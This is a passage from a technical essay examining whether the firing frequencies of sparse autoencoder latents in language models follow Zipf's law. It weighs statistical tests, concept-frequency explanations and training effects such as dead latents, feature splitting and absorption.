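A peaked histogram rules out a pure power law over the whole dictionary. The frequencies of the more common latents, to the right of the peak, could still follow a power law that breaks down among rarer latents, as word frequencies do, or they could form the upper half of a log-normal distribution.

Ayonrinde also tried fixing in advance how many tokens each latent fires on. Loss recovered, a measure of how well the language model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activation, was more than 10% higher when these numbers followed a Zipf distribution than when they were all equal. Ayonrinde takes this as additional evidence that natural features are not uniformly distributed, which is reasonable. But a log-normal distribution is not uniform either, so the same experiment with log-normal numbers would be more informative.

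### Difficulties specific to latents

A researcher could run the procedure unchanged on firing frequencies, but the result would be hard to interpret. The cutoff is the most serious problem, because it removes the rare latents. In the Zipf–Mandelbrot example, a cutoff at a firing frequency of 0.1% would keep 3,933 latents, or 16% of the dictionary. A power law that passed the test would still be untested on the other 84%, including nearly all the latents for which its predictions differ from the log-normal's.

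Firing frequencies also have an upper limit that the formula ignores. A latent cannot fire on more than 100% of tokens, but a power law with a = 2 fitted above 0.1% predicts that about four of those 3,933 latents would. When a is 2 or less, the average of an unlimited power law is infinite, whereas the average firing frequency has to equal L0 divided by the number of latents. The published fits for language models all fall in this range. The remedy is to use a power law that stops at 1:

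p(x) = (a − 1) x^(−a) / (x_min^(1−a) − 1), for x between x_min and 1

The p-values assume that the observations are independent. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), which applied the likelihood-ratio test to the number of connections per node in networks, states this assumption. Latents are not independent, because one SAE learns them all together and, under the TopK rule, whether one latent fires depends on how strongly the others activate. If training replaces one general latent with five narrow ones, six frequencies change at once. The effective number of observations is therefore smaller than the number of latents, but it is not obvious by how much.

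Counting noise also affects the test, especially for the rarest latents. Because Gao and colleagues revive dead latents during training, they describe a frequency of one in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum density". A latent at that minimum would fire 1.5 times on average in the sample behind their histogram. The training rule and counting noise would both affect the shape of such a histogram at its extreme left.

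With enough data, by contrast, any small deviation from a law becomes statistically significant, as Altmann notes. The smallest gap D that counts as significant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is about 26 times smaller for a dictionary of 16 million latents than for one of 24,576. A simple law could pass in the small dictionary and fail in the large one even if it described both equally well. Altmann therefore recommends comparing simple laws with each other rather than asking whether any one of them is exactly true.

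The exponent can also depend on whether each latent or each firing counts as an observation. Counting latents gives 24,576 observations for the example dictionary, and rare latents dominate the fit because they are the most numerous. Counting firings gives 3.2 billion observations for a sample of 100 million tokens, and frequent latents dominate. For the same reason, the maximum-likelihood exponent for *War and Peace* is 1.84 when each distinct word is an observation and 1.20 when each occurrence of a word is one.

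### Testing with correlated data

Neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same document and subject, so firings come in clusters. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) studies how clustering affects these tests. It separates two assumptions that the standard tests combine: that the data follow the proposed distribution, and that the observations are independent. A low p-value means at least one is false, but does not show which.

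They demonstrated this on artificial sequences of numbers from 1 to 1,000 that followed a power law by construction. At each step, the program had a 1% chance of proposing a fresh draw from the power law, and otherwise proposed a number close to the current one. It then accepted or rejected the proposal by a rule that guarantees the sequence follows the power law in the long run. The standard test should have rejected the power law for about 5% of such sequences, but it rejected it for nearly all sequences of 100,000 numbers. Correlated data contain fewer independent observations than data points, so they stray further from the true distribution than the test allows.

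To solve this, they shuffle the data, draw a smaller sample and run the test on that. They choose the sample size by measuring how far apart two observations have to be before they are effectively independent. In the artificial data this distance was 407 steps, so 100,000 numbers were equivalent to about 245 independent ones. In samples of up to that size, the test had the correct rejection rate of 5%.

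Gerlach and Altmann then tested proposed laws against four real data sets. Using the full data sets, they rejected all four laws. After the correction, they could no longer reject the laws for earthquake magnitudes or for the gaps between occurrences of "the" in *Moby Dick*. The result for Zipf's law in *Ulysses* was uncertain, and they still rejected the power law for connections between parts of the internet.

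The correction makes false rejections less likely, but it reduces the 59,555 earthquakes to about 75 independent observations. Clauset and colleagues found that 100 observations were too few to distinguish a power law from a log-normal or even an exponential. Gerlach and Altmann stress that failing to reject a law does not confirm it.

For SAEs, the natural unit is the passage or document. If firings are independent only between passages, the roughly 195 passages that Peter and Søgaard used are too few for any test to determine the shape of the curve. A sample of 100 million tokens contains about 195,000 passages of the same length.

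Clustering matters most for rare latents. If a latent fires 100 times in bursts of 20, it has only five independent occurrences, and the error in its frequency is about 45%, compared with 10% if all 100 firings were independent. The number of documents in which a latent fires is therefore a better guide to the reliability of its frequency than the number of firings.

### A test for firing frequencies

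The closest published work in machine learning seems to be He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*. They trained small translation models and studied the eigenvalues of the attention weight matrices. They chose the cutoff by Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood and compared the power law with an exponential distribution using the likelihood ratio. That comparison suits their aim of detecting a heavy tail, but it would not be enough to establish a power law, because the exponential is usually easy to rule out. Clauset and colleagues could rule it out for 21 of their 24 datasets, but could rule out the log-normal for only one.

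A suitable test for SAE latents could go as follows:

1. Count firings over at least 100 million tokens of text that the SAE was not trained on, and keep a separate count for each document.
2. Set the cutoff by measurement quality, for example by including every latent that fires in at least 100 documents. Run the analysis again with the cutoff that minimises D, and report what share of the dictionary lies above each cutoff.
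3. Fit a power law that stops at 1, the same law with an exponential cutoff, a double power law and a log-normal that also stops at 1. Include counting noise in each model, so that the fit predicts the observed counts and not the unknown true frequencies.
4. Compare the models by likelihood ratio. To find the uncertainty, resample whole documents instead of tokens, and repeat the analysis on SAEs trained from different random starting points.
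5. Report how far the best model is from the data at each frequency, as well as the p-value.

The first step takes little work by the standards of SAE research, since Ayonrinde has already counted firings over 100 million tokens. On present evidence, the pure power law will probably fit worse than the alternatives once the test includes most of the dictionary. It is harder to predict whether the double power law or the log-normal will fit better, because the straight middle of Ayonrinde's curve favours the double power law, while the histogram of Gao and colleagues favours the log-normal.

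### What a passed test is worth

Clauset and colleagues note that for some purposes it is enough to know that a distribution has a heavy tail, without knowing its exact form. For example, the claim that a few latents account for a large share of all firings does not depend on whether the distribution is a power law or a log-normal.

The choice of distribution matters more for synthetic benchmarks. *SynthSAEBench* uses a Zipf distribution of firing probabilities by default, but it also offers a linear decline, a uniform random distribution and a constant, and users can supply their own. According to its documentation, very rare features are difficult for an SAE to learn, and a log-normal can contain many more of them than a Zipf distribution with the same L0. An SAE's score could therefore depend on a choice of distribution that no one has tested on real latents.

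Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter were sceptical of power laws in general in a 2012 article in *Science*. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their claim that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws examined had failed statistical testing, and challenges it using the study they cite, by Clauset and colleagues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as failing. Clauset and colleagues could not reject a power law for 17 of their 24 datasets, but they rated the support as "good" for only one.

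Stumpf and Porter also argue that researchers usually know too little about the mechanism behind a power law for it to be scientifically useful. This objection applies even if the power law passes every test. Many different mechanisms produce power laws, often with the same exponent, so a good fit does not identify the cause. Steven Piantadosi made the same point about words in a review that Altmann quotes. He wrote that Zipf's law can be derived in so many ways that being able to derive it is "extremely weak evidence for any theory".

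Finding a power law would not show that latents correspond to concepts, because training or a generic random process might produce the same law. Latents could also correspond to concepts without their measured frequencies following a power law. Concepts may not follow an exact power law, and even if they do, an SAE that detects some of them better than others would distort the curve.

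## The view that the curve reflects how often concepts occur

Concepts differ enormously in how often they appear in text. Water, for example, appears far more often than ytterbium. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training lowers the loss most by assigning them to the most common concepts. If each latent fires whenever its concept is present, the ranked frequencies of the latents are those of the concepts.

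Ayonrinde supports this view by comparing features to words. Words are the semantic units of sentences, and features are the semantic units of a language model's computation, so whatever makes word frequencies Zipf-like may also make feature frequencies Zipf-like. Ayonrinde adds that people encounter some concepts more often than others, so latents that match human concepts should also differ in frequency.

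Concept frequencies are almost certainly unequal, but the analogy with word frequencies is weaker support for a particular curve. Each position in a text holds one word, so word frequencies sum to 1, whereas many latents can fire on the same token. For example, a latent for chemical elements may fire wherever a latent for helium does. Researchers also disagree about why words follow Zipf's law. For latents, Ayonrinde suggests that those most active early in training receive the most updates and so become more useful, which would attribute the curve to training rather than to concepts.

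### One latent for each feature

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath show why a limited dictionary favours common features. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, that these features are at right angles to each other, and that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present. The loss then splits into a separate term for each feature, leaving only the number of latents per feature to be chosen.

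In the simplest case, feature i is present on a share p_i of tokens, always with strength 1. If the SAE has no latent for the feature, the loss is 1 wherever the feature occurs. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly, and the only loss is the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature i therefore reduces the average loss by p_i(1 − λ).

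Suppose a dictionary has a latent for feature j but none for a more common feature i. Reassigning that latent from j to i would lower the loss by (p_i − p_j)(1 − λ). The best dictionary of N latents therefore holds the N most frequent features. If we number the features from most to least frequent, its loss is

L(N) = λ Σ_{i≤N} p_i + Σ_{i>N} p_i = λ Σ_i p_i + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

The first term on the right does not depend on N. If p_i = C i^(−s) with s greater than 1, an integral gives a good approximation to the second sum:

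Σ_{i>N} C i^(−s) ≈ C N^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1)

The part of the loss that a larger dictionary can remove therefore falls as N^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.2, doubling the dictionary reduces this part by about 13%.

The first half of this argument does not require a power law, since the best dictionary would hold the N most frequent features even if feature frequencies were log-normal. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath assume a power law because it reproduces the power-law decline in loss that researchers observe as dictionaries grow.

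In this model, a latent fires exactly as often as its feature occurs, so the rank plot for a dictionary of N latents matches the first N ranks of the plot for features. A larger dictionary extends the curve to the right and leaves the rest unchanged. L0 has to rise slightly because the added latents also fire. In the earlier example of 24,576 latents with an L0 of 32, doubling the dictionary would add about 2.7 active latents per token. A TopK SAE with a fixed k cannot increase the number of active latents per token, so some of its existing latents would have to fire less often.

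Real features also differ in strength. Suppose feature i occurs with probability p_i, missing it adds g_i to the squared error, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ. A latent for feature i then lowers the expected loss by p_i(g_i − λ). A rare but strong feature can therefore be learned before a common but weak one, so the order of learning follows frequency only approximately.

### The quantization model of neural scaling

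The derivation mirrors an earlier theory about language models themselves. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory to explain neural scaling laws, in which a model's loss falls as a power law when researchers add parameters or training data. In this theory, a model's knowledge consists of discrete pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most useful quanta first. How often predictions rely on each quantum follows a power law with exponent s.

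If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the remaining loss after n quanta falls as n^(−(s−1)), as in the SAE derivation. If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as the model grows, with the same exponent.

Limited data leads to a different exponent. Suppose a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, it can learn every quantum whose frequency is at least τ/D. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/s), and the loss falls as D^(−(s−1)/s).

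Michaud, Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a synthetic task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.4. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether a specific three of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Performance on each subtask improved abruptly at a certain scale, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) also found that rare features were learned late. With planted features whose frequencies had an exponent of 1.1, neurons dedicated to single features kept appearing after the loss had levelled off, because the remaining rare features hardly affected the loss.

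The evidence from real text is less clear. Across six models in the open Pythia family, Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured a loss exponent of 0.083, which implies s = 1.083 for the quanta. To check this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and computed each token's gradient, which describes how the loss on that token changes with the model's parameters. They clustered tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that these tokens rely on the same quantum. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster size fell with a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the slope is compatible with s = 1.083.

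This is weak support for a power law among concepts. A cluster at rank 1,000 can contain at most ten of the 10,000 tokens, so part of the slope comes from very small clusters. Most clusters also consist of predictions of a single token, so their sizes may partly reflect how often those tokens occur. The method assigns each token to one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute. Michaud, Liu and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

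### What loss curves can show about frequencies

A power-law loss does not reveal the distribution of concepts, because other mechanisms also produce such a loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a toy model in which many features share dimensions. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the loss from interference falls at the same rate. The researchers who proposed this mechanism found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width in open language models, close to the predicted value of 1, but according to the review, this match does not identify the cause. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) obtains a power law from an exponential distribution of the barriers that a network has to cross during training, without assuming any power-law frequencies.

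Neither of those theories is about SAEs, but the exponent of an SAE's total loss can also depend on a feature's geometry instead of the feature frequencies. This can happen if several latents can share one feature and the loss on that feature falls slowly as more latents represent it.

The exponents are also hard to reconcile. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model gives a loss exponent of zero when s is exactly 1, which disagrees with observation. The same formula applies to SAEs, for which Ayonrinde's fit gives s ≈ 1.0. The conflict is less severe if the number of features is finite. With s = 1, M features and N latents, the removable loss is proportional to ln(M/N), and its log-log slope is −1/ln(M/N). For a billion features, the slope changes from −0.09 at 10,000 latents to −0.14 at a million, so the curve could be mistaken for a power law with a small exponent.

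Shallower curves for latents are harder to reconcile with the theory. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured the slope of the rank plot between ranks 100 and 10,000 in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of about 32,000. In their formula the slope is −s, so s is between 0.57 and 0.74, although they take the slopes to imply that s − 1 is between 0.5 and 0.7. With s below 1, the derivation does not give a loss that falls as a power law. Either the curve for features becomes steeper at higher ranks, or latents do not correspond to features one for one. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath warn that absorption, latents for combinations of features, and several latents sharing a feature could distort the relationship.

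### Which concepts have their own latent

A more direct test is to choose concepts, count how often they occur and check which ones have a latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this with three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

The researchers used four categories of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single word names unambiguously and whose frequencies vary widely. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt (for example, "The physicist Richard Feynman") and noted the five latents with the largest activations on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater judged whether any explanation specifically indicated the concept, or a subset of it, as the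 most important part. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists would barely qualify for Feynman if it added "especially Richard Feynman", and would not qualify without that addition.

The estimate of a concept's frequency is the number of times its name appears, with a space on either side, in a sample resembling the SAE's training data. This overcounts concepts whose names have other meanings, such as "lead", which is also a verb.

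Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and very rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. For each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent was similar in all four categories and slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

| Latents in dictionary | Dead | Alive | 1 / alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
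| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. They formed an S-shape on a logarithmic frequency scale, rather than the sharp step of the simple model. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

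This is the best evidence for the concept-frequency view, and it may reveal more about Zipf's law than Templeton and colleagues infer from it. They only speculate about a connection with the law in a footnote. If the one-latent-per-feature model is right, the threshold for a dictionary with N live latents is the frequency of the N-th most common feature. Each dictionary then gives one point on the rank plot of features, without anyone counting how often a latent fires. The three points have a slope of about −1 over roughly one order of magnitude in rank. With s = 1.2, the threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 19 between the smallest and largest dictionaries, instead of about 12. Three approximate points cannot rule out an exponent of 1.2, but they favour one near 1.

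However, the amount of training data could produce the same pattern. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a concept may need to appear in the training data a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it. If that number is τ and the SAE trains on D tokens, the threshold is τ/D. If D grows in proportion to N, the threshold falls in proportion to 1/N, whatever the distribution of concept frequencies. In their scaling experiments, the best number of training steps grew with the number of latents, though somewhat more slowly.

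The dead latents also suggest that the number of latents was not the main constraint in the largest dictionary. About 22 million of its latents were dead, yet the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, all of which Sonnet can name. An optimal dictionary would have used some of the dead latents for the missing boroughs. Frequency clearly affects which concepts get a latent, but in this case probably because it affects what the SAE learns, not because concepts compete for a limited number of latents.

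A concept's frequency could also affect how the language model represents it. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in their data was also rare in Sonnet's. Sonnet may represent such concepts less distinctly, in which case training the SAEs for longer would not fully solve the problem.

Templeton and colleagues also picked concepts whose frequencies covered a wide range. This is sensible for finding a threshold, but the sample cannot show how many concepts there are at each frequency.

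### Forcing latents to fire equally often

Ayonrinde compared equal and Zipf-distributed firing frequencies by changing how often latents fire and measuring the effect on the language model. In this design, called Feature Choice, each latent has a quota of tokens in every batch and fires on the tokens where its pre-activation is highest. For the same total number of firings, quotas from a Zipf–Mandelbrot formula with s fixed at 1 had an advantage of more than 10% in loss recovered over equal quotas.

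The experiments used activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, batches of 1,536 tokens, and an L0 equal to 0.8% of the dictionary. Under equal quotas, each latent therefore fires on about 12 tokens per batch. A concept present on 10% of tokens occurs about 154 times in a batch, so a single latent for it would miss at least 92% of its occurrences. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is usually absent from the batch, but its latent still has to fire on about 12 tokens, so these detections are usually false.

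The result is good evidence that useful latents need unequal frequencies, but it doesn't show that those frequencies must follow Zipf's law, because the comparison has no log-normal version. The comparison also leaves out rare latents. Every latent fires at least once per batch, which is at least 0.065% of tokens, and the power law and the log-normal differ most among latents rarer than that.

The training procedure may also explain part of the advantage. Ayonrinde usually trains an SAE without quotas first, using the extra loss term for latents that fall well below a Zipf curve, and then fine-tunes it with quotas. If the equal-quota version started from such a dictionary, fine-tuning had to undo a Zipf-like pattern that the other version could keep. Training both versions from scratch would remove this doubt.

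### From a concept's frequency to a latent's

Even if a dictionary acquires latents strictly in order of concept frequency, the latents need not fire as often as their concepts occur. Templeton and colleagues tested whether a latent for a concept exists, and such a latent could fire at almost any frequency. For example, if every latent had to fire equally often, a dictionary could still have one latent for each of the most common concepts, but its frequency curve would be flat.

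The best-known latent in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the latent after its strongest activations, because most of its firings are unrelated to the bridge. If the latent fires on every mention of the bridge, but only a tenth of all its firings concern the bridge, it fires ten times as often as the concept occurs.

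Recall, the share of a concept's occurrences on which its latent fires, is even less certain. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring it rigorously at scale, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased examples of text about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They also note that a model can represent a concept through a combination of latents. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but each would fire much more often than the city is mentioned.

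The published numbers suggest that latents could fire far more often than the names of their concepts appear. Suppose the 12 million live latents follow Zipf's law and the rarest fires on one token in 12 million, close to the threshold for concepts. Their frequencies would add up to an L0 of about 17. Templeton and colleagues report only that L0 was below 300. If it was close to 300, either typical latents fire many times more often than the names of their concepts appear, or latent frequencies depart substantially from Zipf's law. Some of the difference would be harmless, since a latent can fire on several tokens of one mention, on a translation, or on a description that omits the name.

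The concept-frequency view can still hold when latents fire more or less often than their concepts occur, as long as the discrepancy is proportionally the same for all latents. A latent's firing frequency is f = p × recall / precision, where p is the frequency of its concept. If the ratio of recall to precision is constant, the whole curve moves up or down on logarithmic axes without changing slope, but a ratio that varies with concept frequency can change the slope. For example, latents for rare concepts might have more false firings. If this made the ratio double with every tenfold drop in concept frequency, concepts that follow Zipf's law with s = 1 would produce latents with a slope of about −0.7, close to one of the Gemma Scope slopes. A shallow curve for latents therefore does not rule out Zipf's law for concepts, nor does a slope of −1 confirm it.

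## The view that training the dictionary shapes the curve

An SAE's loss depends on reconstruction error and sparsity, not on whether latents match concepts. A researcher can therefore change how often latents fire by training the SAE differently on the same language model and text.

Dead latents are the simplest example. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small with k = 32. Up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures, but almost all survived with them. Every token activates 32 latents in either case, so live latents fire on an average of 0.015% of tokens if 90% of latents are dead and 0.0015% if none are. This average changes tenfold even though the concepts in the text are the same.

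### Early firing and later learning

Under the ReLU and TopK rules, a latent gets a gradient from the reconstruction error only on tokens where it fires. Ayonrinde trained SAEs for up to 10,000 steps of 1,536 tokens, or about 15 million tokens. In a run of that length, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens would learn from about 1.5 million tokens, while one that fires on 0.001% would learn from about 150.

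Ayonrinde's explanation for the Zipf-like curve builds on this difference. Some latents fire more than others from the start because of their random initial weights. They get more gradient, improve faster and become useful on more tokens, so they fire even more. This rich-get-richer process, also known as preferential attachment, can produce a power law whatever the data are like, as in Herbert Simon's model of word use.

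There is little evidence for this view in SAEs. The Zipf-like stretch of Ayonrinde's curve grew longer during training, but the untrained SAE had one too, when no latent could have benefited from feedback. Comparing the two curves also doesn't show whether the latents that were frequent at the start were still frequent at the end. That would require tracking individual latents through training.

The feedback is probably weaker than one would expect from the token counts. Most SAE researchers use Adam, an optimiser that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a rarely active latent takes comparatively large steps when it fires. A latent's growth is also limited, because firing on unrelated tokens usually makes the reconstruction worse.

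### Dead and dying latents

Conversely, a latent that fires too rarely can get few updates, become less useful and fire even less. Ayonrinde identifies such "dying" latents by how far they fall below the fitted Zipf curve.

This criterion assumes that a healthy dictionary follows Zipf's law down to its rarest latents. The earlier comparison set a log-normal dictionary of 24,576 latents beside a Zipf–Mandelbrot curve. Measured against that curve, about a fifth of the dictionary's latents would count as dying, even if each of them matched a rare concept perfectly.

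Researchers have several ways to keep latents alive, and all of them affect the rare end of the curve:

- Bricken and colleagues used resampling. They periodically looked for latents that had not fired for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.
- Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss. It takes the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct and trains dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest pre-activations, to reconstruct it. They also started each latent with its encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction.
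- Ayonrinde applied the same kind of loss to dying latents, before they were completely dead.
- A recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts the sparsity penalty at zero and raises it to full strength over the first 5% of training. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, without resampling.

Ayonrinde's version needs particular care as evidence because it gives extra gradient to the latents that fall below a Zipf curve, which may push the dictionary towards that curve. The published fit avoids this problem because it comes from SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained with their own auxiliary loss, which doesn't use a Zipf curve.

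### The cluster of ultra-rare latents

Early ReLU SAEs also had many latents that fired, but extremely rarely. In the very wide dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues, most latents belonged to an "ultralow density cluster", a separate peak at the left of the frequency histogram. In Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, more than half of the latents fired on fewer than 0.01% of tokens.

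Nanda found that the encoder weights of these latents nearly all pointed in the same direction, and that 95% of the latents fired together on one input. If they stood for rare concepts, they should fire on different tokens. Their decoder directions were not similar in this way. The shared encoder direction also appeared in an SAE trained from a different random seed, which suggested that it was a real property of the language model.

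In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation for why the ultra-rare latents fire so seldom. These latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active throughout the dataset. The SAEs subtract a fixed bias before encoding, so these neurons provide an almost constant input. A weight of the opposite sign makes that input's contribution negative, so the latent is less likely to fire. Ordinary latents have similar weights on these neurons, but they also have large weights on others.

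On this explanation, training never gave the ultra-rare latents a useful direction. Whenever one of them fires, the sparsity penalty outweighs any improvement in reconstruction, so the update makes it less likely to fire again. The shared direction comes from the language model only because the model has weakly active neurons that are convenient for switching latents off, so the direction does not represent a concept.

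A simple model shows why such latents might form a cluster instead of dying at once. Suppose that each firing lowers a latent's frequency f by a fixed proportion κ. After t tokens,

f(t) = 1 / (1/f(0) + κt)

where f(0) is the starting frequency. The decline slows down because a rarer latent gets fewer updates. If κ is 1%, a latent that starts at 1% and another that starts at 0.1% will both be near 0.001% after 10 million tokens. Their frequencies then reveal how long the SAE has trained and almost nothing else. The model cannot be the whole explanation, because Nanda saw the cluster drift upwards in frequency late in training.

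Gao and colleagues found no second peak in their TopK dictionaries, which have no penalty on activation size. This fits the explanation, but it is not a controlled comparison because they used a different model and kind of activation. A histogram that includes an ultra-rare cluster is not a sound basis for choosing between a power law and a log-normal, since much of it describes latents that have no function.

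### Splitting one latent into many

Training also affects the frequencies of latents with a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. A dictionary could instead have one latent for "the" and one for physics, but then both would have to fire on each "the" in a physics text. Using one combined latent is sparser, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that their sparsity penalty may push the SAE too far toward such latents.

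They also think the language model itself represents some of these combinations. A one-layer model that stored "the" and physics separately could only add its predictions for each. With a direction for the combination, it can more sharply predict the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics text. Splitting may therefore reflect both the penalty and the model.

In either case, it moves latents from the head of the curve towards the tail. The word "the" makes up about 7% of the words in the Brown Corpus. If 200 latents split its occurrences equally, each would fire on about 0.035% of words.

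This can change individual frequencies greatly without changing the shape of the curve. Suppose that the latents follow f = C r^(−s), and that each splits into m equally frequent parts. All ranks are then m times as large and all frequencies m times as small, which gives

f = C m^(s−1) r^(−s)

The exponent does not change. If s is exactly 1, the new curve lies on top of the old one and extends further to the right. We therefore cannot tell from a slope of −1 whether a dictionary has one latent per concept or ten.

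Actual splits are less even. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes latents in an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B that make the model more or less likely to produce a word with a particular first letter. The latent for "c" fires on 14% of tokens, and a narrower one for "cu" fires on 0.6%. The exponent can change if common concepts split into more parts than rare ones.

### Absorption

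When a dictionary has both a general latent and a narrower one, the general latent may fail to fire where the narrower one does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and studied it using the first letters of words. First letters are a good test case because the correct answer is known for every token.

They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the activation at that word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, as a reference to compare with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs.

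In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with "s". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the language model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 had taken over the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "s", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the "s" direction. Removing latent 1085 reduced the language model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they took the "s" direction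 out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

A small example shows why training favours absorption. Let u be the direction of a general feature and v that of a narrower feature that occurs only where u does. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with two latents and a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
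|---|---|---|
| General latent | u − δv | u |
| Narrow latent | v | v + δu |

If only the general feature is present, the activations of the two latents are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is u. If both features are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the activations in the second case falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours full absorption.

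Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on synthetic data with four features. One was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped firing on those inputs, so it fired on 20% of inputs although its feature was present on 25%.

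Under partial absorption with δ just below 1, the general latent still fires wherever its feature is present, though very weakly in some places, so its frequency is unchanged. In a variant of the experiment where the strength of the common feature varied, its latent had an activation of 0.22 on one input with both features and 0 on another where the common feature was weaker. Small differences in a feature's strength can therefore determine whether its latent fires and whether that occurrence counts toward the latent's frequency.

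Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates.

Latents can also fire too often, depending on the sparsity level. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they fired less often than their concept occurred. They tended to have low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0, so they fired more often. The probes outperformed every SAE, so the activations contained the information that the latents missed. How often a latent for the same letter fires depends on how sparse the researcher makes the SAE, which is direct evidence for the training account.

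Absorption's effect on the whole curve is less certain. It lowers the frequency of general latents but not of narrow ones, so it should flatten the curve. That agrees with the slopes of the two Gemma Scope SAEs, which are both shallow, with the wider SAE's the shallower. But absorption would have to be very strong to turn a slope of −1 into −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000. It would have to silence the latents at rank 100 on about 70% of their concepts' occurrences and hardly affect those at rank 10,000. Chanin and colleagues did not measure how absorption varies with frequency.

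### Several latents for one multi-dimensional feature

Several latents may share one feature if it varies in more than one dimension, like a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. When they trained ReLU SAEs on a circular feature, the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. Tiling can reduce the number of features in the dictionary, because a latent that covers part of a common circle is not available for a rarer feature.

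To predict how an SAE would divide its latents, suppose that feature i is present on a share p_i ∝ i^(−s) of tokens, and that n_i latents reduce the loss on it to n_i^(−c). The best dictionary minimises the sum of p_i n_i^(−c) for a fixed total number of latents. At the minimum, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot help, so one more latent must bring the same benefit everywhere. That benefit is c p_i n_i^(−c−1), which gives

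n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+c)) ∝ i^(−s/(1+c))

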